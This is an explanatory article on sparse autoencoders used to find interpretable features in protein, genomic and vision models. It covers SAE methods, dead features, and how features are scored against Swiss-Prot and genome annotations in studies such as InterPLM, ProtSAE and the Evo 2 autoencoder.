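# Sparse autoencoders for finding interpretable features in protein, genomic and vision models

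## How sparse autoencoders are applied to protein, DNA and image models

A sparse autoencoder (SAE) is a small neural network that rewrites each activation of a larger network as a weighted sum of a few entries from a big learned dictionary. An activation is the long vector of numbers that the larger network computes for each piece of its input. Researchers call the dictionary entries features, and hope that each one stands for a single concept a person can recognize, such as a zinc-binding site in a protein or a dog's ear in a photograph. They developed the method on language models, and since about 2024 have also trained SAEs on networks that process protein sequences, DNA and images.

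### What the networks read and learn to predict

All of these networks split their input into tokens and compute one activation per token at each layer. In a protein model, a token is usually one amino acid. ESM-2, a protein language model from Meta, is trained to predict masked amino acids in a sequence. ESM3, from EvolutionaryScale, extends this training to tokens that describe a protein's three-dimensional structure and function.

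AlphaFold3, from Google DeepMind and Isomorphic Labs, is trained to predict the positions of atoms in a molecular complex from a list of its components, which may include DNA, RNA and small molecules as well as proteins. Networks of this type hold a vector for every pair of tokens as well as one for every token. The pair vectors are awkward for an SAE because there are so many of them: a complex of 500 tokens has 250,000 pairs. *PairSAE* (Migliorini, Rontogiannis and colleagues, 2026) addresses this in Boltz-2, a model of similar design, by compressing the pair information into one summary per token before encoding it.

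Evo, from the Arc Institute and its collaborators, reads DNA one nucleotide at a time and learns to predict the next one, much as a text model predicts the next word. Vision transformers cut a picture into square patches, so a 224-by-224-pixel image with 16-by-16-pixel patches becomes 196 tokens. CLIP, from OpenAI, learns to match images with their captions. Meta's DINO models learn from images alone. One copy of the network learns to reproduce the output of a second, slowly updated copy that receives a different crop of the same picture.

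Most of these training tasks don't label concepts. ESM-2, for example, is trained without binding site labels, so if its activations distinguish binding sites from the rest of a protein, the likely reason is that the distinction helps it predict masked amino acids.

### Why single neurons are hard to read

Collecting the inputs that most strongly activate a single neuron (one coordinate of the activation) shows what some neurons represent, but many others are polysemantic, meaning that they respond to unrelated kinds of input. In *Towards Monosemanticity*, Bricken, Templeton and colleagues (2023) mention a neuron in an image classifier that responds to both cat faces and the fronts of cars, and one in a small language model that responds to academic citations, English dialogue, HTTP requests and Korean text.

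The leading explanation is superposition, in which a network represents more concepts than it has dimensions by giving each concept its own direction in activation space and letting the directions overlap. *Towards a mathematical theory of superposition* (2026) illustrates this with three colours represented in two dimensions by directions 120 degrees apart. If only red is present, at strength 1, measuring along the red direction gives 1 and measuring along either of the others gives −0.5, which a network can remove by setting negative values to zero. If red and green are both present at strength 1, measuring along either of their directions gives only 0.5. The network can therefore recover a single colour's strength exactly, but it loses accuracy when colours occur together.

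Sparsity can let a network represent more features than it has dimensions. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage, Hume and colleagues (2022) trained tiny networks to represent five features of unequal importance in two dimensions. When the features were nearly always present, the network kept the two most important and dropped the rest. When each feature was absent 80% of the time, it stored four, in two opposed pairs, and at 90% it stored all five, arranged as a pentagon. Larger spaces can hold many more features, because the number of nearly perpendicular directions grows exponentially with the dimension. However, these were toy networks, and Elhage and colleagues said it was very unclear what to generalize to real ones.

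A polysemantic neuron isn't proof of superposition. Bricken and colleagues give the example of a single on-off neuron in a network whose input always contains exactly one of four features, each with a different correct next token. If the neuron fires only for the first feature, the best achievable prediction loss is ¾ ln 3, about 0.8. If it fires for two of them, the loss is ln 2, about 0.7. Training therefore favours the polysemantic neuron, even though there is no superposition. Whether or not superposition is the cause, a single neuron is the wrong unit to interpret, so researchers look for directions instead.

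### Encoding and reconstructing an activation

Write $x$ for an activation with $d$ numbers and $n$ for the dictionary size, the number of features, which is normally much larger than $d$. A standard SAE computes

$$z_{\text{pre}} = W_{\text{enc}}(x - b) + b_{\text{enc}}, \qquad z = \sigma(z_{\text{pre}}), \qquad \hat{x} = b + \sum_{i=1}^{n} z_i d_i .$$

The bias $b$ is a fixed vector, subtracted before encoding and added back at the end. The encoder matrix $W_{\text{enc}}$ produces one number per feature, the pre-activation. The function $\sigma$ sets most of these numbers to zero, and the decoder adds up the feature directions $d_i$, each multiplied by its resulting value $z_i$. Training uses no labels and adjusts the matrix, the directions and the biases to reduce the reconstruction error $\|x-\hat{x}\|^2$ over millions or billions of activations.

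SAEs differ mainly in $\sigma$. The older method uses ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero, and adds an L1 penalty, $\lambda \sum_i z_i$, to the error. The penalty encourages sparsity but also shrinks values that should be large. In *Scaling and evaluating sparse autoencoders*, Gao, Dupré la Tour and colleagues (2024) drop the penalty and use a TopK rule, which keeps the $k$ largest pre-activations on each token and sets the others to zero. This sets the number of active features directly, whereas the L1 method controls it only indirectly, through $\lambda$.

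JumpReLU gives each feature its own learned threshold $\theta_i$ and passes a pre-activation through unchanged if it exceeds the threshold, so different tokens can have different numbers of active features. Rajamanoharan, Lieberum and colleagues (2024) introduced it for SAEs in *Jumping Ahead*. They penalize the number of active features directly, but a small change in a threshold usually leaves that number unchanged, so ordinary gradient descent gets a zero gradient. They therefore estimate the effect of a small change from the pre-activations in a narrow window around the threshold. On Gemma 2 9B, a language model from Google, JumpReLU reconstructed activations at least as well as TopK at equal sparsity, and randomly chosen features from the two methods received similar human and automated ratings. Their encoder also omits the initial subtraction of $b$, so $b_{\text{enc}}$ has to absorb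 any constant offset in the activations.

For example, an SAE with five features might be trained on three-dimensional activations whose first coordinate is close to 10 on every token, and learn the bias $b = (10, 0, 0)$. Assume that $b_{\text{enc}}$ is zero and that the encoder uses the same directions as the decoder. Subtracting the bias from the activation $x = (12, 4, 3)$ gives $(2, 4, 3)$. Feature 1 has the direction $(0.6, 0.8, 0)$, so its pre-activation is $0.6 \times 2 + 0.8 \times 4 + 0 \times 3 = 4.4$. The other four pre-activations are computed the same way.

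| Feature | Direction | Pre-activation | ReLU | TopK, k = 2 | JumpReLU, all thresholds 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | (0.6, 0.8, 0) | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 | 4.4 |
| 2 | (0, 0, 1) | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 | 3.0 |
| 3 | (0, 0.8, −0.6) | 1.4 | 1.4 | 0 | 0 |
| 4 | (0.8, 0, −0.6) | −0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 5 | (−1, 0, 0) | −2.0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

With TopK the reconstruction is

$$\hat{x} = (10,0,0) + 4.4\,(0.6, 0.8, 0) + 3\,(0,0,1) = (12.64,\ 3.52,\ 3),$$

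and the squared error is $0.64^2 + 0.48^2 = 0.64$. Three numbers have become two active features plus a known bias. Plain ReLU would keep feature 3 as well, and the error would rise to about 1.52, because feature 3's direction is not at right angles to the other two and its contribution disturbs theirs. This is the interference of superposition again, now inside the SAE, and further training would shift the weights to reduce it.

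There is no obviously right value for the dictionary size $n$. Bricken and colleagues trained dictionaries of 512 to 131,072 features on the same 512 neurons. Larger dictionaries reconstruct better, but Gao and colleagues point out that an infinitely wide SAE with $k = 1$ could store a separate entry for every activation and reconstruct perfectly without finding any structure. Well before that limit, single concepts start to split across several features. *Sparse Autoencoders Find Highly Interpretable Features in Language Models* (Cunningham, Ewart and colleagues, 2023) reports several features for apostrophes, each for a different context. *Sparse Autoencoders for Mechanistic Interpretability in NLP* (Lamsiyah, Danilov and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 138 studies of SAEs on language models, also describes absorption, in which a specialized feature activates in place of a broader one on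 some inputs. For instance, a general kinase feature might stay at zero on the kinases that have a narrower feature of their own, so an inactive feature is weak evidence that the information is missing.

### Dead features

A dead feature is one that never activates on any input in a large evaluation set, whose size is set by convention. Gao and colleagues count a feature as dead if it has not activated in 10 million tokens. *SynthSAEBench* (2026), a benchmark built on synthetic data, evaluates over a million samples and reports that some of its "dead" features still activate, but very rarely. Percentages of dead features are therefore not strictly comparable between studies that use evaluation sets of different sizes.

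Dead features tend to stay dead because a feature that is zero on every token gets no gradient from the reconstruction error for its own weights. The gradient for feature $i$'s decoder direction is proportional to $z_i$, which is zero. The gradient for its encoder row passes through $\sigma$, which is flat wherever it outputs zero, whether the pre-activation is negative or is positive but outranked by $k$ others. The shared bias $b$ still learns through the active features and can sometimes bring a dead one back.

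Gao and colleagues found that up to 90% of features were dead when they took no precautions. They reduced this to 7% in their largest SAE, which had 16 million features, by starting the encoder as a copy of the decoder's directions and adding a second loss that trains dead features to reconstruct what the live ones missed. Bricken and colleagues had earlier used a cruder method, periodically resetting the encoder weights of dead features to match data points that the SAE represented badly.

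These remedies come from work on language models and are less reliable on other kinds of models. Simon, Adams and Zou (2026), in *On the Relationship Between Activation Outliers and Feature Death in Sparse Autoencoders*, found protein and vision models on which most of the dictionary stayed unused even in the best configuration, and traced this to activation dimensions with large, near-constant values. (In the worked example, with $b$ still at zero, feature 5 would have a pre-activation of −12, and no token with a positive first dimension could activate it.) If 70% of the features in a dictionary of 32,000 are dead, only 9,600 are left to represent the model's activations.

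### From natural images to proteins

The idea behind sparse autoencoders predates deep learning and was first applied to images. In *Emergence of simple-cell receptive field properties by learning a sparse code* (1996), Olshausen and Field asked whether sparsity alone could account for the response properties of cells in the visual cortex. They took patches of 16 by 16 pixels from ten photographs of the American northwest and looked for 192 patterns whose weighted sums could reproduce any patch. They minimized the squared error plus a penalty on spreading the weights over many patterns, which is essentially the loss of a ReLU SAE. The patterns started from random values and became short, oriented, edge-like strokes at various scales, close to what simple cells respond to. Principal component analysis, which looks for directions of greatest variance and has no sparsity term, gave patterns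 that covered the whole patch and mostly didn't resemble the receptive fields of any known cells.

Squared error gives most weight to whatever varies most, which in photographs is the coarse light and dark. Olshausen and Field therefore first filtered their images to even out this variation, a step known as whitening. In their protein work, Simon and colleagues whiten activations for a related reason.

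In *Sparse coding with an overcomplete basis set* (1997), Olshausen and Field went on to study the case that matters for superposition, in which there are more patterns than the input has effective dimensions. Their algorithm found the weights for each image by a separate optimization. An SAE replaces that optimization with a single pass through the encoder, which is cruder but takes much less computation. Bricken and colleagues accepted the cruder method for language models because it scales to billions of activations and because a stronger method might recover features that the network's own simple layers can't use.

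In 2023 that group and Cunningham and colleagues independently reported that SAE features in small language models were easier to interpret than neurons. To measure this, Cunningham and colleagues had a language model describe each feature from examples, then predict from the description alone where the feature would be active. SAE features scored better than neurons, random directions and principal components in early layers, but had little advantage in the final layer. In 2024 Gao and colleagues trained SAEs on GPT-4.

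Researchers soon applied SAEs to biology as well. *InterPLM* (Simon and Zou, 2024) expanded the 320 dimensions in each layer of a small ESM-2 protein model into roughly ten thousand features. Other groups then trained SAEs on ESM-2, structure predictors and the DNA model Evo 2. Researchers also returned to vision, this time using the activations inside an image model rather than the pixels. Unlike most ordinary text, proteins have databases in which experts have marked what each stretch of a sequence does. But hardly anyone can look at the highlighted letters in a string of amino acids and see what they have in common, as anyone can with highlighted apostrophes in text.

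### What "usable" can mean

Being alive is a minimum requirement for a feature. It does not indicate what the feature represents, since even a feature that fires on every token is alive.

A feature is recognizable if the inputs that activate it share something a person can name. Naming it from its strongest examples alone is risky. Lamsiyah and colleagues treat a description as a hypothesis and rank the evidence for it from weakest, where the label merely fits some selected examples, to strongest, where the label still predicts the feature's behaviour on near misses and separates it from similar features.

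Features can also be predictive, meaning that a probe (a simple classifier or regression) trained on them can recover some property of the input. A successful probe does not by itself show that the SAE contributed anything, because the SAE only rearranges information already in the activations and loses a little of it. The probe should therefore be compared with one trained on the original activations, using the same data.

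Establishing that a feature affects the output requires an intervention. To raise feature 2 in the worked example from 3 to 5, it is better to add $2 \times (0,0,1)$ to the true activation, giving $(12, 4, 5)$, than to feed the network an edited reconstruction. The reconstruction also introduces its own error, so any change in the output may come from the edit or from that error. Even editing the true activation can mislead. Lamsiyah and colleagues describe a counterexample in which the edited direction combined a component that tracked the concept but had no influence on the output with a normally dormant component that did. The edit changed the output through a route the network had not been using. Conversely, removing a feature the network uses may have no effect if a redundant pathway carries the same information.

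Two SAEs trained on the same activations from different random starting weights can learn different dictionaries, so a feature found in only one of them is weak evidence of what the network represents. Finding a feature in both is only limited evidence that the network learned it, because the pattern may have been present before the network was trained.

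## Matching features to protein annotations

Researchers can use existing protein annotations to check whether a feature is recognizable, rather than judging by eye. In Swiss-Prot, the expert-reviewed part of the UniProt database, curators have marked which amino acids form a protein's binding sites, helices, zinc fingers and other known parts. If a feature is active on the amino acids with one of these labels and on few others, the label is a reasonable first guess at what the feature represents.

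### How the test works

Simon and Zou designed the version of this test that later protein studies build on. They trained ReLU SAEs with 10,240 features for each of the six layers of ESM-2-8M, the smallest ESM-2 model, using activations from 5 million proteins. They then converted the Swiss-Prot annotations of 50,000 proteins into yes-or-no labels for each amino acid. Each type of label, such as "Nudix box" or "disulfide bond", is a concept. They used half of the proteins to select matches and the other half to score them, and kept the 433 concepts with more than 10 separate regions or more than 1,500 amino acids in the selection half.

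A label is either present or absent, but a feature's strength varies continuously, so the comparison needs a cut-off. Simon and Zou divided each feature by its largest value on the Swiss-Prot proteins, so that it ran from 0 to 1, and tried cut-offs of 0, 0.15, 0.5, 0.6 and 0.8. At each cut-off they computed precision $P$, the share of the feature's active amino acids that carry the label, and recall $R$, the share of the labelled material that the feature finds. The F1 score combines the two and is high only when both are high:

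$$F_1 = \frac{2PR}{P+R}.$$

They kept the best cut-off for each pair of feature and concept.

With 10,240 features, 433 concepts and five cut-offs, there are about 22 million comparisons per layer, and some will look good by chance. To reduce chance matches, Simon and Zou counted a feature-concept pair as a match only if its F1 was above 0.5 in both the selection half and the scoring half. However, many Swiss-Prot proteins are close evolutionary relatives, and Simon and Zou describe no step that keeps relatives in the same half. The scoring half is therefore probably an easier test than a set of proteins unrelated to those in the selection half.

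### Counting regions instead of amino acids

Ordinary recall works badly when a label covers much more of the protein than the feature does. One of Simon and Zou's features activates on two conserved positions in tyrosine recombinases, enzymes that cut and rejoin DNA. Every amino acid it marks lies inside a recombinase domain, so its precision is perfect. But the domain is hundreds of amino acids long, so the feature's recall is only 0.011.

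Simon and Zou therefore kept counting precision per amino acid but counted recall per region. A labelled region counts as found if the feature is active on at least one of its amino acids. The recombinase feature is active in all 45 domains in the test set, so its recall becomes 1.

| | Precision | Recall | F1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counting amino acids | 1.0 | 0.011 | 0.022 |
| Counting regions for recall | 1.0 | 1.0 | 1.0 |

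The second row is the domain-adjusted F1. It seems the fairer score here, because a feature that activates at the same two positions in every recombinase and nowhere else is clearly responding to something about recombinases. However, the adjustment is generous in several ways.

Full recall is easy to reach under this measure, because a feature only has to activate once in each labelled region. When recall is 1, the F1 is above 0.5 as soon as precision exceeds one third, so a feature can match a concept even though nearly two thirds of the amino acids it marks lie outside the label. Even a feature that activates on a random tenth of all amino acids will almost certainly hit every region of 180 amino acids at least once, giving it a recall of 1. Its precision equals the share of all amino acids that carry the label, so it scores poorly on rare labels but can score well on very common ones.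 Its F1 is about 0.02 for a label that covers 1% of amino acids and 0.5 for one that covers a third, where ordinary recall would give 0.15.

The adjustment also makes the name less precise. "Tyrosine recombinase" describes the region in which the feature is active, but the feature marks two positions within that region. A second feature that marked two other positions there would get the same name and score.

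A feature's best-matching label can also be too narrow. Simon and Zou describe three features that all match the beta barrel of TonB-dependent receptors, proteins in the outer membrane of bacteria. One, with an F1 of 0.998, is specific to these receptors. The other two, at 0.793 and 0.611, respond to beta barrels more generally. All three pass the 0.5 threshold, so a reader who saw only the best-matching label would think they were all specific to these receptors.

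### What InterPLM found

Simon and Zou ran the same test on ESM-2's individual neurons and on SAEs they trained on a scrambled copy of ESM-2. They made the copy by shuffling the values within each weight matrix and bias vector. This keeps the same values but destroys the arrangement learned in training.

| | Units per layer | Matching units in the best layer | Concepts matched in the best layer |
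|---|---|---|---|
| SAE features | 10,240 | 2,548 | 143 |
| Neurons | 320 | 46 | 15 |
| SAE features, shuffled ESM-2 | 10,240 | 0 | 0 |

These counts come from the 2024 preprint. In the abstract of a revised version, Simon and Zou give rounder figures (thousands of features per layer and hundreds of concepts) and add a comparison between model sizes.

Comparing the 2,548 matching SAE features with the 46 matching neurons overstates the SAE's advantage, because the SAE has 32 times as many units. As a proportion, 25% of SAE features matched some concept, against 14% of neurons in their best layer. The number of concepts covered is a more informative comparison. The SAE covered a third of the 433 concepts and the neurons only 3%, although the SAE also had far more chances to match each one.

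Simon and Zou's matching method also put neurons at a disadvantage, because it would miss a neuron that represents a concept with strongly negative values. They rescaled each neuron from its minimum to its maximum and counted it as active when its value was high. SAE features can't go negative, so this rule doesn't disadvantage them.

The SAEs for the shuffled model had as many features as those for the real model and were given the same proteins, but none of their features matched a Swiss-Prot concept. Evidently, a large dictionary is not enough to produce matches, and the trained weights matter. The comparison isn't perfectly even, because Simon and Zou used agreement with Swiss-Prot to pick the best of 20 SAEs for each layer of the real model, but the best of only six for the shuffled one. Still, 14 more attempts seem unlikely to have turned zero matches into thousands.

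The shuffled SAEs still learned hundreds of features for individual amino-acid types, because even a shuffled network gives glycine a different input vector from lysine, and an SAE can pick up the difference. A feature that is active on every glycine is therefore easy to recognize but provides almost no evidence of what ESM-2 learned.

Larger protein models seem to yield more matches. Simon and Zou report in their revised abstract that the 650-million-parameter ESM-2 captures substantially more concepts than the 8-million-parameter one. Yang, Yang and Parsan, in *Scaling Sparse Autoencoders to Interpret Protein Structure Prediction*, report a further increase at 3 billion parameters. They use Matryoshka SAEs, which divide the dictionary into nested groups. The first group must reconstruct the activation alone, then the first two together, and so on, which pushes the early features towards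 broad patterns and leaves details to the later ones. These SAEs were trained on 10 million sequences, or 2.5 billion tokens, according to *Towards Interpretable Protein Structure Prediction with Sparse Autoencoders* (2025).

### When the feature disagrees with the database

The test treats Swiss-Prot annotations as ground truth, but curators haven't labeled everything. When a feature correctly activates where a label is missing, the test counts it as a false positive. Labeling is slow work. According to *MotifAE Reveals Functional Sequence Patterns from Protein Language Model*, to identify a motif experimentally, biologists must locate regions in several proteins that share a function and then align them, and the Eukaryotic Linear Motif database held only about 350 motifs by 2025.

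Simon and Zou found features that suggest missing annotations. One feature activates on a single conserved amino acid in the Nudix box, a short motif in a family of enzymes. All but one of the proteins that strongly activated it had the Nudix label in Swiss-Prot, and InterPro, a database of protein families and domains, lists a Nudix motif for the exception. Another feature pointed to proteins missing a label for the peptidase S1 domain. A third suggested where sugar-carrying molecules and magnesium bind in some bacterial enzymes, but Simon and Zou say these sites would need further work to validate.

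Biologists normally fill in missing labels by searching for similar sequences with a program such as BLAST and copying their annotations. In a review of the preprint on PREreview, a site where researchers comment on unpublished papers, the reviewers ask whether this would have worked for the unlabelled Nudix protein, and whether TrEMBL, the automatically annotated part of UniProt, already had the label. If so, the SAE has repeated what a long-established method can do with little computation. The result would still be good evidence that the feature represents the Nudix box, since InterPro's label played no part in choosing it, but it would be a poor argument for using SAEs to annotate proteins.

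### Labels written by a language model

Across layers, fewer than 20% of InterPLM's features match any Swiss-Prot concept. To describe the rest, Simon and Zou used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, a general-purpose language model from Anthropic. For each of 1,200 random features, they collected about 40 proteins whose activations ranged from zero to the strongest. They gave Claude a table with each protein's Swiss-Prot record, the feature's maximum activation in the protein, and the positions and types of the amino acids with the highest activations. Claude then wrote a detailed description of the feature and a one-sentence summary.

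To validate a description, Simon and Zou gave it back to Claude with the records of other proteins and asked it to predict the feature's maximum value in each. The median correlation between predicted and actual values was 0.72. The correlation was 0.98 for the Nudix feature. It was still 0.80 for a feature that matches no Swiss-Prot concept, whose summary mentions conserved glycine, alanine and proline in the sugar-binding domains of glycosyltransferases.

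This test is easier than it looks. Claude was given each new protein's name, family and recorded functions. If a feature is active in glycosyltransferases, Claude can score fairly well just by knowing which proteins are glycosyltransferases, whether or not the description is right about glycine and alanine. The score also depends only on the maximum activation in each protein, so a description can name the wrong part of the right protein without lowering the score. And the proteins with no activation were chosen at random, so few of them will have been hard cases, such as a related enzyme that lacks the motif.

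Simon and Zou also checked whether features with good Swiss-Prot matches get more accurate descriptions, and found almost no relationship (a correlation of 0.11). They take this as a sign that language models can describe features that the database doesn't cover. It also means the two tests measure largely different things.

### Features for protein families

In *From Mechanistic Interpretability to Mechanistic Biology*, which introduced the InterProt feature browser, Adams, Bai and colleagues (2025) compared features with whole protein families instead of labelled regions. They trained TopK SAEs on the 650-million-parameter ESM-2. For each feature, they looked up the InterPro family of the protein that activated it most, then measured how well the feature's strength separated members of that family from other proteins. They called a feature family-specific if its F1 score was above 0.7.

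Adams and colleagues' test is stricter than InterPLM's in two respects. Each feature is tested against one candidate family, rather than matched to the best of hundreds of concepts. They also grouped the Swiss-Prot proteins at 30% sequence identity before splitting them into training and test sets, which makes the test harder by keeping most close relatives of the training proteins out of the test set. The drawback of using one candidate family is that a feature gets no credit if its top-ranked protein is unusual.

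Many features are specific to one protein family. One is active on the central helix of beta-lactamases, the enzymes that let bacteria resist penicillin, but is barely active on similar helices in other proteins. Others are general, such as a feature for disordered regions (stretches without a fixed shape) that is active across many families. Even the general features were often narrower than expected. Adams and colleagues found several features for helices rather than one, including features for the start of a helix, buried helices and helices of a certain length.

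They also sorted features by the shape of their activation along the sequence, using the rules below. A "stretch" is an unbroken run of amino acids on which the feature is active, and the lengths given are medians for the strongest stretch.

| Category | Rule |
|---|---|
| Dead | Active on no test sequence |
| Not enough data | Active on fewer than 5 sequences |
| Periodic | More than 10 activations per sequence, stretches shorter than 10, and over half of the gaps between activations take the same two values |
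| Point | Stretch of length 1 |
| Short motif | Stretch longer than 1 and shorter than 20, with under 80% of the sequence active |
| Medium motif | Stretch of 20 to 49, with under 80% active |
| Long motif | Stretch of 50 to 299, with under 80% active |
| Whole | Over 80% of the sequence active |
| Other | None of the above |

These categories don't require annotations, so they also apply to features that nobody can name. They narrow down what a feature could mean but don't determine it. A periodic feature might follow a repeat, such as the glycine at every third position in collagen, while a feature that is active over the whole sequence more likely reflects the type of protein.

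Family-specific features were most common in the early-to-middle layers and rarer towards the end. Features in later layers also tended to activate on shorter stretches of the protein. Adams and colleagues suggest that short, specific activations may suit the later layers because these layers must produce a prediction for each amino acid.

The number of family-specific features also depended on the SAE. It rose when Adams and colleagues allowed fewer active features per token ($k$) and when they enlarged the dictionary ($n$), though enlarging the dictionary left the mix of activation shapes much the same. They suggest that sparsity has this effect because family identity may be among the most useful things to record when only a few features can be active. Any count of the families ESM-2 represents therefore depends on $k$ and $n$. The finding that ESM-2 encodes something like family membership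 does seem robust, and it agrees with earlier evidence that protein language models rely heavily on resemblance to known relatives.

### Features in structure predictors

Migliorini and colleagues extended the annotation test to the structure predictor Boltz-2. Their PairSAE, which has 16,384 features, summarizes the pair vectors by how each token behaves as the first and as the second member of a pair. The same features must reconstruct both the token vectors and the pair vectors. For a pair of tokens $i$ and $j$, the decoder adds a contribution from the features of $i$ to one from the features of $j$. Because it only adds these contributions, the reconstruction can't fully capture a property of the combination, such as whether two particular amino acids touch.

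They scored the features against UniProt labels by recall per token and by recall per complex, where one correct hit is enough for the whole complex to count. The per-complex measure is at least as lenient as counting regions, and the two columns below give an idea of how much such leniency affects the scores.

| Share of concepts with F1 of at least 0.5 | Recall per token | Recall per complex |
|---|---|---|
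| PairSAE, layer 33 | 29.1% | 53.2% |
| PairSAE, layer 64 | 24.0% | 49.6% |
| Neurons of ESM-2 650M, last layer | 0.8% | 19.7% |

Counting per complex, the more lenient method, roughly doubles PairSAE's score and multiplies the neurons' score by about 25. Reporting only the per-complex scores would make the neurons look good, even though almost none of them traces the extent of a label. The choice of method matters less for labels that cover only a few amino acids. A PairSAE feature for the active site of proteases scored 0.93 under both methods on the HIV-1 protease, whereas one for membrane-spanning segments rose from 0.58 to 0.65 with per-complex counting.

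The table is weaker evidence that the SAE helped, because it compares SAE features from Boltz-2 with neurons from ESM-2. The two models differ, and Boltz-2 was trained on structures that weren't in ESM-2's training data. Neurons from Boltz-2 would have been the right comparison.

Migliorini and colleagues also tried to explain Boltz-2's predictions of how tightly a small molecule binds to a protein. A regression on 291 of the 16,384 features accounted for about half of the variation in those predictions ($R^2 = 0.528$). Most of the ten most influential features were active on the small molecule, where UniProt has no labels, so they can't be identified by matching them to its annotations.

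### Training on the annotations

*ProtSAE* (Liu, Lei and colleagues, 2025) trains a sparse autoencoder on the 15-billion-parameter ESM-2 so that some of its features match known concepts. It reserves one feature for each labelled concept and leaves the rest free. A small classifier learns to predict the concepts from the ESM-2 activation, and each reserved feature uses the direction the classifier learned for its concept. Training to reduce reconstruction error can change how strongly the feature responds but not its direction. When the classifier gives a concept a probability above one half, ProtSAE raises the reserved feature to at least the average value of the free ones, because otherwise the decoder tended not to use it. Another loss term encodes known relations between concepts, such as one protein function being a special case of another.

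The labels came mainly from the Gene Ontology, a standard vocabulary for what proteins do and where in the cell they do it. Liu and colleagues took 15 of its terms and looked for the features that best separated proteins with each term from proteins without it. ProtSAE's features had clearly higher F1 scores than those of ordinary SAEs. They also used each method's features to predict protein function, averaging the results over three sets of labels.

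| | Best F-measure | Area under precision–recall curve | Area under ROC curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| TopK SAE | 0.444 | 0.379 | 0.565 |
| Linear probe on ESM-2's activations | 0.537 | 0.522 | 0.751 |
| ProtSAE | 0.579 | 0.487 | 0.797 |

Higher is better in every column. The gap between the ordinary TopK SAE and the linear probe suggests that an SAE trained only to reconstruct loses much of the information about function, or at least makes it harder to extract. ProtSAE recovers this information, and does better than the probe on two of these measures and worse on the third. When Liu and colleagues let the reconstruction error alter the reserved directions, prediction got much worse and reconstruction slightly better, so the two goals do conflict.

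A match between a feature and an annotation means something different in ProtSAE than in InterPLM. Simon and Zou trained InterPLM's SAEs without labels, so the features might not have matched any annotation. ProtSAE's reserved features match because they were trained to. Their success shows that ESM-2's activations contain the information, as a linear probe would also show, but not that ESM-2 represents the concept as a separate unit. This may not matter to someone who wants a labelled feature for a known function, but it makes the reserved features unsuitable for discovering how the network organizes proteins.

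### What a match leaves open

Researchers often name features to explain a model's predictions. In 2021, Bonnie Berger's group at MIT used a protein language model to predict which parts of viral surface proteins are unlikely to mutate in ways that escape the immune system, and so to propose vaccine targets for influenza, HIV and SARS-CoV-2. According to MIT News, the researchers could not tell how the model reached its predictions. This motivated Gujral, Bafna and colleagues (2025) to apply SAEs to such models in *Sparse autoencoders uncover biologically interpretable features in protein language model representations*.

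A feature's match with an annotation is only partial evidence that it explains a prediction, because the model may not rely on that feature to make the prediction. Simon and Zou tested for this reliance by intervention, but only for simple glycine patterns.

A match also doesn't show whether a feature represents a function or the protein family that has it. If nearly every protein with a given binding site belongs to one family, a feature for the site and a feature for the family will get similar scores. Unrelated proteins with the same function would help to tell them apart. For example, the unrelated peptidase families S1 and S8 independently evolved the same arrangement of three catalytic amino acids, so a feature for the catalytic mechanism should be active in both. Related proteins that have lost the function would also help, and the PREreview reviewers ask whether features for binding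 sites change in such proteins.

*Decoding Loss-of-Function Variants with Sparse Concept Features of ESM-2* offers some evidence that annotation-matched features are linked to a protein's function and not just its family. It uses laboratory measurements of the effects of many single amino-acid changes on a protein. The more positions at which a change pushed an annotation-matched feature below its normal level, the more function the protein had lost. A feature that recognized only the family would probably respond little to a single change. But a damaging change also tends to make a sequence look less like its relatives, which might weaken a family feature too.

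The test is least informative about features without a match, which are the large majority. Such a feature may represent biology that nobody has described, a known pattern that curators haven't labelled, a mixture of several things, or an accident of training. Its F1 scores will be low in all these cases. *Mechanistic interpretability of fine-tuned protein language models for nanobody thermostability prediction* looked for features that track the heat resistance of small antibody fragments, and still relied heavily on experts examining features by hand to work out what they mean physically.

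## Matching features to genome and gene annotations

Genome databases mark genes, exons, binding sites for regulatory proteins and other features of DNA, so researchers can score a DNA model's features much as they score a protein model's. The scores are harder to interpret, partly because genomes are so long and their labels are incomplete.

### Why DNA is harder to score

Most proteins have a few hundred amino acids, whereas Evo 2, the successor to the DNA model Evo, accepts up to a million nucleotides at once. Many of the elements biologists want to find are far shorter than that. For example, a binding site for a regulatory protein is often only about ten nucleotides long.

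When a label is rare, even a low false positive rate greatly reduces precision. Suppose a label covers one nucleotide in a thousand, and a feature is active on all of those and on 1% of the rest. The feature then marks about ten wrong nucleotides for every right one. Its precision is 0.09 and its F1 score is 0.17, even though it is correct on 99% of nucleotides.

Many labels are also missing or vague, including those for phages, the viruses that infect bacteria. Lindsey, Pershing and colleagues (2026) note in *LAMBDA*, a benchmark for DNA models, that most phage genomes remain poorly characterized. Some phages insert their DNA into the chromosome of the bacterium they infect, and biologists call this inserted DNA a prophage. Prophages mutate quickly and lose genes, so bacterial genomes contain many degraded remnants, and it is inherently difficult to decide where one begins and ends. If the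 edge marked by a feature is a thousand nucleotides away from the one a curator chose, a score that counts nucleotides treats the whole difference as the feature's error.

A nucleotide can have several correct labels because it may lie in a gene, in the sequence encoding a helix of the gene's protein, and in a prophage at the same time. A feature active there may respond to any of these.

### The Evo 2 autoencoder

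The company Goodfire and the Arc Institute trained the best-known SAE for DNA, which Brixi, Durrant and colleagues included in their 2026 *Nature* paper on Evo 2. The SAE expands the 4,096 dimensions of layer 26 in the 7-billion-parameter version of Evo 2 into 32,768 features.

Goodfire's *Interpreting Evo 2*, from February 2025, describes an SAE that uses BatchTopK, a variant of TopK that keeps the largest $k \times B$ feature values across a batch of $B$ tokens instead of the largest $k$ on each token. A complicated stretch of DNA can therefore have more active features than a simple one. Goodfire also trained ReLU SAEs and reports that BatchTopK gave a lower training loss and features that looked equally crisp. The training data was an even mix of DNA from eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus, such as animals and plants) and prokaryotes (such as bacteria).

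Goodfire picked layer 26 of Evo 2 7B's 32 layers because its features looked the most interesting in an initial inspection of several layers. This is later in the model than the layers Goodfire usually uses in language models. Goodfire tentatively suggests that a model with little more than four letters to choose from needs fewer layers to turn what it has computed into a prediction.

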